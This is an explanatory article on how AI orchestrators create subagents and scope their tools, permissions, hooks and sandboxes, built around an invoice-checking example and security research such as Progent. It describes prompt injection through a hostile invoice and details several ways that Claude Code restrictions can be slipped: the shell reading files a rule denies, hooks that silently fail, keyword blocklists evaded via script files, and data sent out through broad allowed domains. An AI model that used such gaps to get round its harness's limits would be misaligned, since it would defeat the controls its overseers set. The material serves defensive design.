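# Creating specialised AI subagents from task descriptions: permissions, tool scoping and least privilege

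## Agents, subagents and the authority they hold

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as those for opening files, querying a database or sending email, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Some agents can also create other agents to do parts of a task. The agent that divides the work is the orchestrator, or parent, and the agents it creates are subagents, or children. Each subagent has its own instructions, working text and access to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic uses this arrangement in its coding assistant, Claude Code, and in the research feature of its chatbot, Claude.

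Deciding what a program may access is an old problem in computer security. For conventional software, a developer can usually do this in advance, because someone has specified the operations the program will perform. But an orchestrator defines its subagents' jobs during the work, often from a few sentences of description, and something has to determine which files, accounts and recipients each new subagent can reach.

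### From model to agent

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. A tool is an operation that outside software can carry out at the model's request, such as reading a file or searching the web. The developer gives the model each tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.

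Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose a user wants to know the total on an invoice. The software sends the model the question and descriptions of the tools. The model responds with a structured block of text that names a file-reading tool and gives the location of the invoice. Software outside the model then reads the block, opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation. The model's next output may be another tool call or the final answer. This cycle is the loop in Anthropic's definition of agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (*How we built our multi-agent research system*, 2025).

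The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and enforces limits on them. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses the word for the "core agent loop and execution logic" beneath its coding agent Codex. A harness also handles tasks such as managing what goes into the context window. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex harness does not depend on any particular LLM, so a limit in the harness can stay in place when the model changes.

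The model proposes an action and the harness performs it. If a model produces a call to delete an entry from a company's accounts, whether as part of a sensible plan, by mistake or because someone tricked it, the entry is deleted only if the harness executes the call. A developer can therefore set a limit in code outside the model, where nothing said in the conversation can remove it. An instruction in the prompt that forbids deletions works only to the extent that the model follows it.

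The limits that a developer's software places on an agent have two weaknesses. First, a limit can be no more precise than the check that enforces it, so a harness that runs any command the model issues permits many different actions at once. Second, the developer's software does not run every tool. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. A developer can decide whether to offer a server tool, but the developer's software does not intercept individual calls before they run.

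In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) define a tool invocation to include any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. They argue that each request needs its own authorization decision, rather than one broad approval at the start. Reads carry risk too, because they are how confidential data and hostile text get into the context window.

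### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting an AI application to a new data source used to require custom code for that pair. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that makes data or tools available, such as a company's calendar or accounts. An MCP client is the application that connects to the server.

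The July 2026 version of the standard makes each call a self-contained request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The announcement's example calls a tool named "search" with the argument "otters". The tool's name is in the request's header and the argument is in the body, so a gateway (a checkpoint that forwards traffic) can allow or refuse the call without opening the body. A gateway that reads only headers could let an agent read the accounts and stop it from changing them, but it could not distinguish a request for one invoice from a request for another.

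The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread fast. Its maintainers report close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits, though downloads are only a rough guide to how many people use it. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on the world. It has become easy to give an agent more tools than it should have. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require any particular way of involving that person. It treats tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself.

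### Why an agent creates other agents

The usual reasons for using subagents have more to do with quality and cost than with security. The first is to keep irrelevant material out of the main agent's context window. In Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a customer-support agent diagnosing a technical fault looks up an order and adds more than 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of order history to its context, most of them irrelevant to the fault. A subagent can read the history in its own context and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

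Separate contexts also let the work run in parallel. Anthropic's research feature has a lead agent that plans the search and several subagents that each pursue one part of it. When the company asked for all the board members of the information technology firms in the S&P 500, this system found them, while a single agent searching sequentially did not. Specialisation is another reason to use subagents. Anthropic advises that an agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to choose the right one, and that conflicting instructions, such as being patient with customers and strict with code, work better in separate prompts. A parent agent can also save money by giving simple jobs to a cheaper model, which Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists among the uses of subagents.

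In Anthropic's internal test of mid-2025 models, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. Anthropic was testing its own product on its own questions, and part of the gain probably came from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. It also reported that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so going from one agent to several roughly quadruples token use. Anthropic's more recent guidance puts that increase at 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks. Anthropic also says that some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt.

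Security is also a reason to use subagents. The Claude Code documentation lists "enforce constraints" among their uses, since the software can restrict which tools each subagent gets. But the developer has to set those restrictions. A Claude Code subagent whose definition has no tool list inherits most of its parent's tools, so a developer who splits a task only to save context may end up with several agents that each have nearly all the tools the first one had.

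### Principals, credentials, permission and authority

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and therefore "the unit of accountability". A person, a program or an agent can be a principal. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals around an AI agent in five layers: the human user, the organisation that configures the agent, the orchestrator, its subagents, and the tools and services.

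A credential is something a principal presents to prove its identity or its right of access, such as a password or a digital token. Establishing identity is authentication, and deciding whether to allow an action is authorization. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service may identify the calling agent and still be unable to determine whether that agent is allowed to take a given action on a user's behalf.

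A permission is a rule that lets an agent perform a given operation directly. Authority is everything the agent can bring about, including through other agents that act on its output. An agent can easily have authority without the matching permission. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates this with a computer's password file. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file even though the system's access rules give him no permission to do so.

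Bob's authority depends on which permissions exist and also on how Alice behaves. Permissions are easy to list, but working out authority requires knowing what every program along the way will do with what it receives. Miller and Shapiro note that an analyst who looks only at permissions can get, at best, a reliable "no" or a "maybe" on whether Bob could gain a given authority. Reading Alice's code may narrow the "maybe" if she is a conventional program, but this is much harder if she is a language model, because her behaviour depends on whatever text she reads.

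They also showed how far a program's authority can exceed what its job requires. The Unix command `cp` copies one file to another, given two file names. To open whatever files the user names, `cp` must run with the user's right to open any file. The command `cat` can make the same copy using two files that the shell has already opened for it. On most systems `cat` also runs with all the user's rights, but it doesn't need them. A parent agent has a similar choice when it delegates. It can give a child agent the name of a folder and the means to search it, or the material itself.

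In prompt injection, an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. This can happen because the model receives both the user's instructions and the material as text in one context window, and may mistake one for the other. Surapani and colleagues treat this as an authorization failure, in which the agent gives content from an untrusted source the authority of the human user. Their example is an email inbox, which the agent is authorized to read but any stranger can write to.

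### An invoice check with three subagents

For example, a user asks a finance assistant to check the March supplier invoices against the ledger, the company's record of its accounts, and to email the discrepancies to the finance lead. The assistant is an agent with eight tools. It can open and change files in its folder with `file_read` and `file_write`, and run commands on the machine with `shell`. It can read and change the ledger with `ledger_read` and `ledger_write`, read a mailbox and send email from it with `mail_read` and `mail_send`, and retrieve web pages with `web_fetch`. The folder contains 600 files, 40 of which are March invoices.

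The assistant acts as orchestrator and creates three subagents. Each returns its result to the assistant, which passes it to the next.

| Subagent | Starts from | Does | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The 40 March invoices | Reads them | A table of what they contain |
| Matcher | The extractor's table | Reads the ledger and compares | A list of discrepancies |
| Notifier | The matcher's list | Writes to one address, the finance lead's | An email |

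An outsider wrote one of the 40 invoices and hid instructions in it for whatever agent opens the file. If the assistant did the whole job alone, the model reading those instructions could also call `shell`, `ledger_write` and `mail_send`. When the job is split, the extractor reads the hostile text and the notifier handles the email. This helps only if something outside the models withholds the other tools from the extractor, because an extractor that inherits all eight tools is about as useful to the outsider as the undivided assistant.

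Suppose the extractor holds only `file_read`. Its table goes to the matcher, and the matcher's list goes to the notifier, so a false amount or a stray sentence in one cell could reach the finance lead's inbox. The extractor is in Bob's position because it has some authority over an email that it has no permission to send.

Least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its job requires, suggests that none of the three subagents should have all eight tools. The user didn't specify whether `file_read` should open 600 files or 40, how much of the ledger the matcher may see, or whether the notifier can choose its own recipient. What should each subagent be able to do, and who ensures it?

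## How a task description becomes a specialised subagent

In most current systems, the specification for a subagent is short: a name, a sentence about when to use it, a prompt describing its role and, optionally, a list of tools, a choice of model and some limits. An orchestrator may use a specification that a developer wrote earlier or write a new one during a task. Whoever writes the specification also decides what the subagent can access, sometimes without noticing.

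### Creating the extractor, step by step

Suppose the finance assistant from the invoice check runs in Claude Code and needs its extractor. It first has to decide whether to split the task. Anthropic recommends keeping work in the main conversation if it needs frequent back-and-forth or its phases share a lot of context, and delegating work that is self-contained and can end in a summary. Reading 40 invoices to produce one table is a good candidate for delegation.

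The assistant then picks a subagent that matches the task, using the descriptions of the available subagents in its context. If none fits, it can use a general-purpose subagent, or the user can ask for a new definition.

The extractor receives two pieces of text. Its system prompt describes the standing role: read supplier invoices, return the supplier, date and amount of each, and list any unreadable files. The task message, which the orchestrator writes for this one job, names the folder and the month. A new subagent doesn't see the user's conversation, so a great deal depends on this message. If the user mentioned ten minutes ago that credit notes count as negative amounts, the extractor knows this only if the assistant repeats it. (Claude Code does load the project's standing instruction files into most subagents, so a rule written there gets through.)

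The model, tools and working folder are set next. The extractor runs on its parent's model by default, but its definition can specify a cheaper one, and the assistant can override that choice when it launches the subagent. The tool list comes from the definition. The extractor starts in its parent's working folder unless the definition specifies a separate copy of the project.

A subagent normally remembers nothing from earlier runs. A developer can give it a persistent folder for notes, but this also enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files so that the subagent can maintain them. An extractor that should have only `file_read` would therefore gain write access if a developer gave it a folder for remembering supplier names.

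A turn limit stops a subagent that gets stuck. By default, Claude Code also limits subagents to 20 running at once and three layers of nesting, but it does not limit how many a session can create in total. Some systems limit time as well. Google's Gemini CLI gives its built-in general agent ten minutes and 20 turns, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses.

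The extractor usually runs in the background. Claude Code withholds some built-in tools from background subagents, so the same definition can give a subagent fewer tools in the background than in the foreground. The assistant receives only the extractor's final report. If the extractor reaches its turn limit before finishing, Claude Code marks the report as partial and the assistant can resume the work.

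A prose report is awkward when the next agent needs a table. Barbaste and colleagues also describe a stricter arrangement that OpenAI's Codex has for repetitive jobs. Codex launches one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet and requires every result to follow the same format. With one row per invoice, 40 invoices would mean 40 extractors, each handling a single document.

### What the specification controls

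The main fields are much the same across systems. The table below follows Claude Code's, with values that would suit the extractor.

| Field | What it controls | For the extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Name | How the orchestrator identifies the subagent | `invoice-extractor` |
| Description | When the orchestrator delegates to it | Reads supplier invoices and returns a table |
| System prompt | Role, method, form of the answer, when to stop | The columns to fill; stop after the last invoice |
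| Tools | Which tools the model can see and call | `file_read` |
| Model and effort | Cost and ability | A cheaper model |
| Permission mode | Which calls need a person's approval | Ask about anything except reading |
| Isolation | Whether it shares its parent's files or works on a copy | A copy |
| Memory | What it keeps between runs | Nothing |
| Turn limit | How long it can continue | 60 turns |
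| Hooks | Scripts that check calls before they run | Block any path outside the 40 files |

Claude Code requires only a name and a description for a subagent, so a developer can create a working one without deciding what it can access. Claude Code also ignores any field it does not recognise and reports no error in the session, so a developer who mistypes `disallowedTools` as `disallowedTool` creates a subagent that keeps the tools they meant to block.

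The tool list can only grant or withhold whole tools. It can't limit `file_read` to 40 particular files, so the extractor also needs a hook.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how the open-source coding agent OpenDev turns a specification into a running subagent. OpenDev first chooses the tools, using a fixed set of safe ones if the specification lists none. It copies the configuration, changing the model if the specification names a different one. It then constructs an agent whose model sees descriptions of only the listed tools, and installs the role prompt. Each call to the subagent begins with an empty message history.

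OpenDev once had separate kinds of program for planning, exploring code and generating web pages. Bui abandoned them because some subagents needed a mixture of abilities. Every agent in OpenDev, including the main one, is now the same program with different parameters, so a subagent's specialisation has to come from those parameters.

### Predefined, generated and one-off roles

Systems differ in how much of the specification exists before the task begins. With predefined roles, the orchestrator only has to choose a subagent. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, for instance, can search and read code but lacks the tools for writing and editing files, and Claude calls it to understand code without changing it. The orchestrator chooses based on each subagent's description, so a vague description can send the job to the wrong one. Descriptions also take up context, and Claude Code warns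 the user when they exceed 15,000 tokens in total.

A predefined role helps security mainly because a person can read it before anything runs. But its author can't foresee every task, so a general "document reader" for the finance department could probably open all 600 files in the folder, even when the job involves only 40.

A model can also write a subagent definition for later use. If a user describes the subagent they want, Claude writes a file containing the name, description, tool list, model and system prompt, and Anthropic tells the user to check it. The running session picks up the file within seconds. Barbaste and colleagues found that the model in the coding agent OpenCode generates only an identifier, a note on when to use the agent and a system prompt. It doesn't generate a tool list, so the new agent's access depends on OpenCode's separate permission rules. Claude's file at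 least shows the user the proposed access, although the tools Claude proposes may not be the right ones. An error in a saved definition also persists, because later tasks reuse the definition.

The most dynamic systems build a subagent for a single job. *Cutscene Agent* (Kuaishou GameMind Lab, 2026) describes a system that makes short story scenes for video games. Its director agent has ready-made specialists for animation, camera work and sound, and can also construct custom subagents as it works. A session can exceed 60 tool calls, many of which depend on earlier ones, and a subagent can handle a narrow part of the scene in its own context. Similarly, a program that launches Claude Code can pass in a subagent definition that lasts only for that session.

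A one-off subagent can fit its task more closely than any predefined role. For example, an orchestrator could specify a subagent that only extracts data from a particular set of 40 invoices. But nobody reviews the specification unless the system pauses for approval, and the orchestrator may already have read hostile text that could influence what it writes.

### Deciding to split from the wording of a request

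The decision to split a task comes before all of this, and a formula can make it. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, present a framework for running agents on small language models, which cope badly with long prompts and long chains of reasoning. EffGen scores each request from 0 to 10 before any agent starts work:

score = 0.15 × length + 0.25 × requirements + 0.20 × domains + 0.20 × tools + 0.20 × reasoning

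The software scores each factor out of 10 by looking for words and punctuation. The length score depends on the word count. Each question, conjunction, numbered item or semicolon adds 2 points to the requirements score, and each field of knowledge whose keywords appear adds 2.5 points to the domains score. The tools score depends on how many kinds of tool the wording implies. The reasoning score ranges from 3 for words such as "list" to 9 for words such as "design".

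The request "Check the March supplier invoices against the ledger and email the discrepancies to the finance lead" has 16 words (2 points), one conjunction (2 points) and, presumably, one domain (2.5 points). "Check" probably counts as simple reasoning (3 points). Even if the tools factor reached its maximum of 10, the total would be only 3.9. The formula is predictable and takes little compute, but it measures how a request is worded. Replacing "check" with "analyze" would add 0.8, though the ledger would be just as sensitive and the email would go to the same person.

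The rest of the procedure uses the score:

1. EffGen shortens the prompt and adds relevant material from memory.
2. If the score is below a threshold, one agent does the whole task.
3. If not, EffGen splits the request into subtasks and works out which depend on which.
4. Independent subtasks run in parallel, and a final step combines their answers. Dependent subtasks run in order, and the last one gives the answer. A mixture runs in an order that respects the dependencies, with independent parts in parallel.

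The invoice check would run in order because each subagent needs the previous one's result. In this procedure, every subtask receives the same model and the same registry of tools, so even a sensible division of the work doesn't limit access. Access for a particular subtask has to be restricted separately.

In the first step, if a prompt is still too long after compression, EffGen cuts it at a sentence boundary to fit the small model's limit, so a restriction at the end might never reach the model.

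In tests with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, Srivastava and colleagues found that scoring requests in advance improved results by 3.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 7.9% for one with 32 billion. They also report 23% less wasted computation. These gains in success and computation are little evidence of whether the subagents had suitable access.

### How well models delegate

In Claude Code, Codex and similar products, the model itself decides when to delegate. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models make this decision on 166 tasks from eight kinds of work, including course administration, academic research and stock-market analysis. For each task, they wrote an ideal plan for whether and when to delegate, and to which kinds of subagent. They judged that delegation would help with 89 tasks and that a single agent was efficient enough for the other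 77.

Ding and colleagues then tried four arrangements, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the general arrangement, the main agent could call a planner, a read-only explorer, and a coder that could also write. The specialised arrangement kept the planner but replaced the explorer with four read-only experts, such as a literature researcher and a financial analyst, and the coder with two experts that could write. The other two arrangements used the general subagents. In the plan-first arrangement, the main agent had to consult the planner before starting, and in the oracle arrangement, its prompt included the ideal plan.

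| Arrangement | Missed delegation | Needless delegation | Match with ideal plan | Performance | Efficiency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 52.8% | 9.0% | 27.1% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 31.2% |
| Specialised | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 50.4% | 48.0% | 33.1% |
| Plan-first | 15.7% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 42.1% | 29.4% |
| Oracle | 2.2% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 23.6% |

Missed delegation is a percentage of the 89 tasks, and needless delegation of the 77. The last three columns compare each arrangement with a single agent on tasks where the main agent delegated. A value of 50% means the two did equally well, and a higher value favours delegation. A cost value of 33.1% means the specialised arrangement cost about twice as much as a single agent.

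Ding and colleagues conclude that specialised subagents are the best practical arrangement. Their overall score multiplies the match with the ideal plan by the average of the last three columns, giving 20.8% for specialised subagents and 11.6% for general ones. But almost all of that gap comes from the match, since the averages are close (43.8% and 42.9%). The specialised roles seem to have made the model much more likely to delegate, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have, without improving the results much.

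The oracle results support this. With a nearly perfect plan, the general subagents took fewer steps than a single agent but solved about as many tasks, at more than three times the cost. Much also depends on what counts as an ideal plan. Ding and colleagues wrote theirs to maximise parallel work and keep exploration out of the main agent's context, and another team might have divided the 89 tasks from the 77 differently.

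Models varied widely in the specialised arrangement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 72 of the 77 tasks (93.5%) that didn't call for it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 delegated much less readily, and it was the only one of eight models to improve on its single-agent results in performance, efficiency and cost. Across the whole benchmark, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and its cost fell by $0.40 per task. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse and cost more with subagents than without. Ding and colleagues built their test harness on Moonshot's own Kimi-Code, which may have suited Kimi K3.

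They also compared individual runs and found 625 cases in which the delegating setup helped and 703 in which it hurt. In 305 of the 625, the main agent solved the task without delegating. In over half the cases where a single agent succeeded and the delegating setup failed, the cause was a subagent's failure that carried through to the final result. The invoice check is vulnerable to this because the matcher works only from the extractor's table.

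### Does a role prompt make a different agent?

Research systems gave agents roles before the current products did. In 2023 and 2024, systems such as CAMEL, ChatDev and MetaGPT had models act as members of a simulated human organisation. MetaGPT's roles included a product manager, an architect and an engineer. Another system, TDAG, generated agents to suit the subtasks it had identified.

These research designs have largely given way to harnesses in which the main agent decides as it works which other agents to call. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven harnesses and found that nine supported multiple agents and none imported a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain or AutoGen. They also compared versions a few months apart and saw rules about behaviour move from prompts into configuration.

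Experience with OpenDev suggests one reason for that move. Its early subagents had their own role prompts but the same tools as the main agent. Bui reports that this cluttered their contexts, confused their roles, and caused conflicts when parent and child both tried to update the same to-do list. Restricting each subagent to the tools for its role improved "both focus and efficiency", though Bui gives no measurements. It also prevented an exploring subagent from changing files by accident.

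Still, prompts do affect behaviour. OpenDev's code explorer used to read the same files repeatedly, and Bui fixed this by adding explicit stopping conditions to its prompt.

There is little measured evidence on the effect of role prompts alone. MS-Eval's specialised subagents differed from the general ones in their prompts, tool lists and descriptions, so the comparison can't isolate the prompt's effect. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who had software improve a coding harness automatically and then tested the components separately. Tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) accounted for the improvement, and the system prompt alone did not. The experiment concerned one general coding agent, so it is only indirect evidence about roles.

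A subagent can be useful even without a specialised role, because it works in a separate context. Claude Code, for example, can create a fork, a subagent that receives its parent's system prompt, tools, model and entire conversation but keeps its intermediate work out of the parent's context.

Suppose two extractors have the same careful role prompt, but one has only `file_read` and the other has all eight of the assistant's tools. They would probably produce the same table from the 39 ordinary invoices, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them. The difference in tools would matter on the fortieth invoice, which contains hidden instructions.

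## Instructions, tool lists and enforced limits

A developer who wants the extractor only to read invoices could say so in its prompt, leave the other tools off its list, or have software inspect its tool calls. People call all three "restricting" a subagent, but they give very different protection.

### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What enforces it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model's own compliance | A mistake by the model, or hostile text that it reads |
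| Tool list | The harness, which offers the model only the listed tools | A listed tool that can do the work of an unlisted one |
| Call check | The harness, or a person it asks, just before the tool runs | A careless approval, or whatever the approved call goes on to do |
| Argument check | Code that compares the path, recipient, query or amount with a rule | A harmful value that the rule permits, or a forbidden one written differently |
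| Environment | The operating system, a network proxy, or the service that holds the data | A wrong setting, or a tool that runs outside the protected environment |

The notifier, for example, should email only one address. Its prompt could include "email only the finance lead". Its tool list could contain only `mail_send`, but that would still let it email anyone. A call check could require a person's approval before any email goes out, and an argument check could compare the recipient with the finance lead's address. The company's mail server could also block delivery outside the company, whichever program sent the message.

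In Claude Code, permission rules provide most of the checks on calls. A `deny` rule blocks a call, an `ask` rule sends it to a person for approval, and an `allow` rule lets it run without approval. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, an `allow` rule doesn't block anything, so allowing `git status` does not forbid any other command. If no rule covers a call, the outcome depends on the subagent's permission mode, which its parent's mode can override.

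Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that people who repeatedly click "approve" may pay less attention to what they are approving. An approval can also apply more widely than the person intended. According to Anthropic, when a background subagent asks for permission and the user chooses an answer that lasts for the session, Claude Code applies that answer to the main conversation too.

### Complete mediation

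Complete mediation is the principle that a system should check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles in 1975, and Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by calling for a separate authorization decision on each tool request.

Such a check has two parts. A decision component compares the call with the rules and returns yes or no. An enforcement point holds the call until it receives that result, then runs or refuses it. The enforcement point has to be outside the model, on the only route to the tool, or the model could bypass it.

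Claude Code's pre-call hooks separate deciding whether to allow a tool call from enforcing that decision. Before a tool runs, Claude Code sends the details of the call to a script that the developer wrote. The script can block the call by exiting with code 2, and Claude Code enforces the decision by running the tool or withholding it.

A correct hook script can't enforce a limit if it doesn't run. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a hook on macOS or Linux "fails instead of blocking anything" if its script isn't executable. Claude Code also skips the hooks in a project's subagent definition until the user has marked the folder as trusted, but it still runs the subagent. In both cases the subagent works normally without the limit, so a developer would have to test the hook with a forbidden call to notice that it is missing.

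A hook can also cover too few calls. In an example from Anthropic, two settings together limit a hook to shell commands that match `rm *`, the usual command for deleting files. A Python program that deletes the same files doesn't match, so the hook's script doesn't run.

Even a harness that checks every tool call may miss most of what a subagent does. A shell command is a single call, but it can start a program that opens a thousand files, and the harness checks only the command. The UT Austin slides note that a rule denying Claude's `Read` tool access to a user's login keys doesn't stop the shell command `cat` from printing them, and that a rule against commands beginning with `rm -rf` doesn't stop a script that deletes files. The slides describe such rules as guardrails against accidents, not as security against a determined program.

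### Rules about arguments

To let the notifier write to only one person, something has to check the recipient. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that places a checking module between an agent and its tools, with rules about both the tool and its arguments. In their notation, rules for the extractor and the notifier might look like this:

```
allow file_read when { path in [the 40 invoice paths] }
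allow mail_send when { to == "finance-lead@company.example" }
```

Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern, and a `forbid` rule blocks calls that meet its conditions. For each call, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules for that tool and puts the `forbid` rules first.
2. It applies the first rule whose conditions the call meets.
3. If the call meets none of them, it blocks the call.

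Progent blocks every call that no `allow` rule covers, so its `allow` rules restrict the agent, unlike those in Claude Code. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return a message. By default it returns an explanation and tells the agent to continue with the user's task by other means.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can also propose new rules as the work proceeds. For example, the notifier might at first be allowed to write to anyone in the finance department. Once the assistant looks up who leads the department, the model could propose a rule that allows only the lead's address. But if the model had just read a hostile invoice, it could propose a rule that adds an outsider's address.

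Progent separates the two cases without trusting the model. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P blocks. Progent applies narrowings automatically. It treats any other change as an expansion, even one that removes more than it adds, and sends it for approval. To compare the policies, it uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would accept and the old one would refuse. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but never grow, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

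Progent was tested on AgentDojo and ASB, two public sets of agent tasks in which some material contains injected instructions. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also wrote the rules.

| Test | Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | Initial rules only | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updated rules, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
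| AgentDojo | A person reviews the initial rules and each expansion | 0% |
| ASB | No defence | 70.3% |
| ASB | Updated rules, every expansion approved automatically | 3.9% |
| ASB | Rules written by hand | 0% |

The agents completed about as many of their proper tasks with Progent as without it. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so monotonic confinement did not contribute to Progent's 1.0% result. The initial rules account for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points of improvement, so the results mainly support writing narrow rules early and blocking everything else. Monotonic confinement may matter more against an attacker who targets the updates. It need not take much of the user's attention, since only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions.

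Shi and colleagues also compared Progent with a defence in which a model chooses the tools a task needs before it starts, and the rest are removed. With this defence, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer of the user's tasks than with Progent. The model could only keep or remove whole tools, so it had to either prevent the agent from sending any email or let it email anyone.

In one experiment, a coordinator directed six subagents for jobs such as banking, travel and email, and Progent blocked more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without it. All seven agents shared a single policy. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can also give each subagent its own policy, which the invoice check would need, but they didn't test that.

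*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen its own rules. This objection seems to concern an earlier version, and the policy comparison in the revised Progent addresses it, provided that someone reviews the expansions. The paper also objects that Progent can be no better than its rules, and this still applies. On ASB, most of the remaining failures were cases where the model allowed hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

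Rules about arguments also have to account for different ways of writing the same thing. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder". A rule that permits any path beginning with `/finance/march/` would permit `/finance/march/../payroll.csv`, a file outside the March folder. The check has to work out which file the path leads to before applying the rule, or accept only exact paths from a list.

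### What a sandbox covers

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. Claude Code has one for shell commands, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The limits apply to every program that a command starts, including those that a check on the command text would miss. If a user has denied Claude's `Read` tool access to the login keys, turning on the sandbox extends the denial to `cat`, because Claude Code merges the file rules into the sandbox's settings.

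According to Anthropic's May 2026 description, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the working folder and its subfolders, but can read almost the whole computer. A proxy outside the sandbox handles network access and permits only approved domains. Anthropic considers both the file and network limits necessary. An agent with open network access could send out the keys it had read, and an agent that could write anywhere might alter the system to get network access.

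Several things can defeat the sandbox:

- If it can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. An administrator can make this a hard failure.
- When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may try the command again outside it. The user then has to approve, unless an administrator has disabled the option.
- The proxy sees the name of the site but not the encrypted contents. If a developer allows a broad domain such as `github.com`, an agent could use it to send data out.
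- Permission to use certain local connections, such as the one that controls Docker, in effect gives access to the whole machine.

The sandbox also doesn't cover Claude Code's own file tools, `Read`, `Edit` and `Write`. These run inside the Claude Code process, which checks them against permission rules. A University of Vermont guide to these controls makes the same distinction and adds that users can widen the sandbox's file access but can't override an administrator's `deny` rule. A subagent with a shell and a file reader can therefore reach the same file in two ways, each with its own enforcement.

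The environment can also limit a subagent by giving it a separate copy of the files. Claude Code can run a subagent in a git worktree, a temporary working copy of a code repository. It then blocks shell commands that would run in the original, or whose use of git it can't verify. This protects the original from unwanted changes but doesn't hide the repository's contents from the subagent.

### Four restrictions that mislead

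The examples in Anthropic's documentation show how far a restriction can be from its description.

Anthropic describes an example code reviewer as "read-only" because its definition leaves out `Edit` and `Write`. But the definition includes `Bash`, the shell tool, because the reviewer is instructed to run `git diff` to see recent changes. A shell can also overwrite files, delete them and run programs. In Claude Code's manual mode, a few harmless commands such as `ls` and `cat` run without approval, while others need it. Anthropic notes that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can. If the user has set sandboxed commands to run automatically, the reviewer could change the code it is reviewing without approval. The assistant could avoid this by running `git diff` itself and pasting the result into the task message. The reviewer would then need only tools for reading and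 searching. An earlier version on the same page has only those tools.

A developer who wants a subagent to keep its shell but never push code might add `Bash(git push *)` to the `disallowedTools` field. Claude Code ignores the part in brackets and removes `Bash`, so the subagent can't run tests either. This is safer than removing too little, but a frustrated developer may delete the entry. To block only the push command, Anthropic recommends a `deny` rule in the general settings, which applies to the main conversation and every subagent. That rule matches the text of commands, so a script that pushes code would probably get past it.

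Claude Code also ignores the brackets in `Agent(worker)` when this entry appears in a subagent's tool list, so the subagent can create agents of any available type, not just `worker`.

Anthropic's example database reader has only the `Bash` tool, and a hook runs a script to check each command before it is executed. The script blocks commands that contain any of nine words, such as `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE`, and lets everything else through. When it blocks a command, it returns an instruction to use only `SELECT` queries, which retrieve data, but it doesn't check for `SELECT` itself.

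The subagent could therefore run a file of database commands, since the forbidden words would be in the file, not the command. It could also call a stored procedure that changes records, or use the shell for something unrelated to databases. In some databases, even a `SELECT` query can create a table. The script also blocks harmless work, such as searching a log for the word "delete" or running a query that uses `REPLACE` to tidy text in its results.

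A read-only database account is a more reliable limit. The database would then reject any change, however the subagent phrased it, but the account would not restrict what else the subagent could do in the shell.

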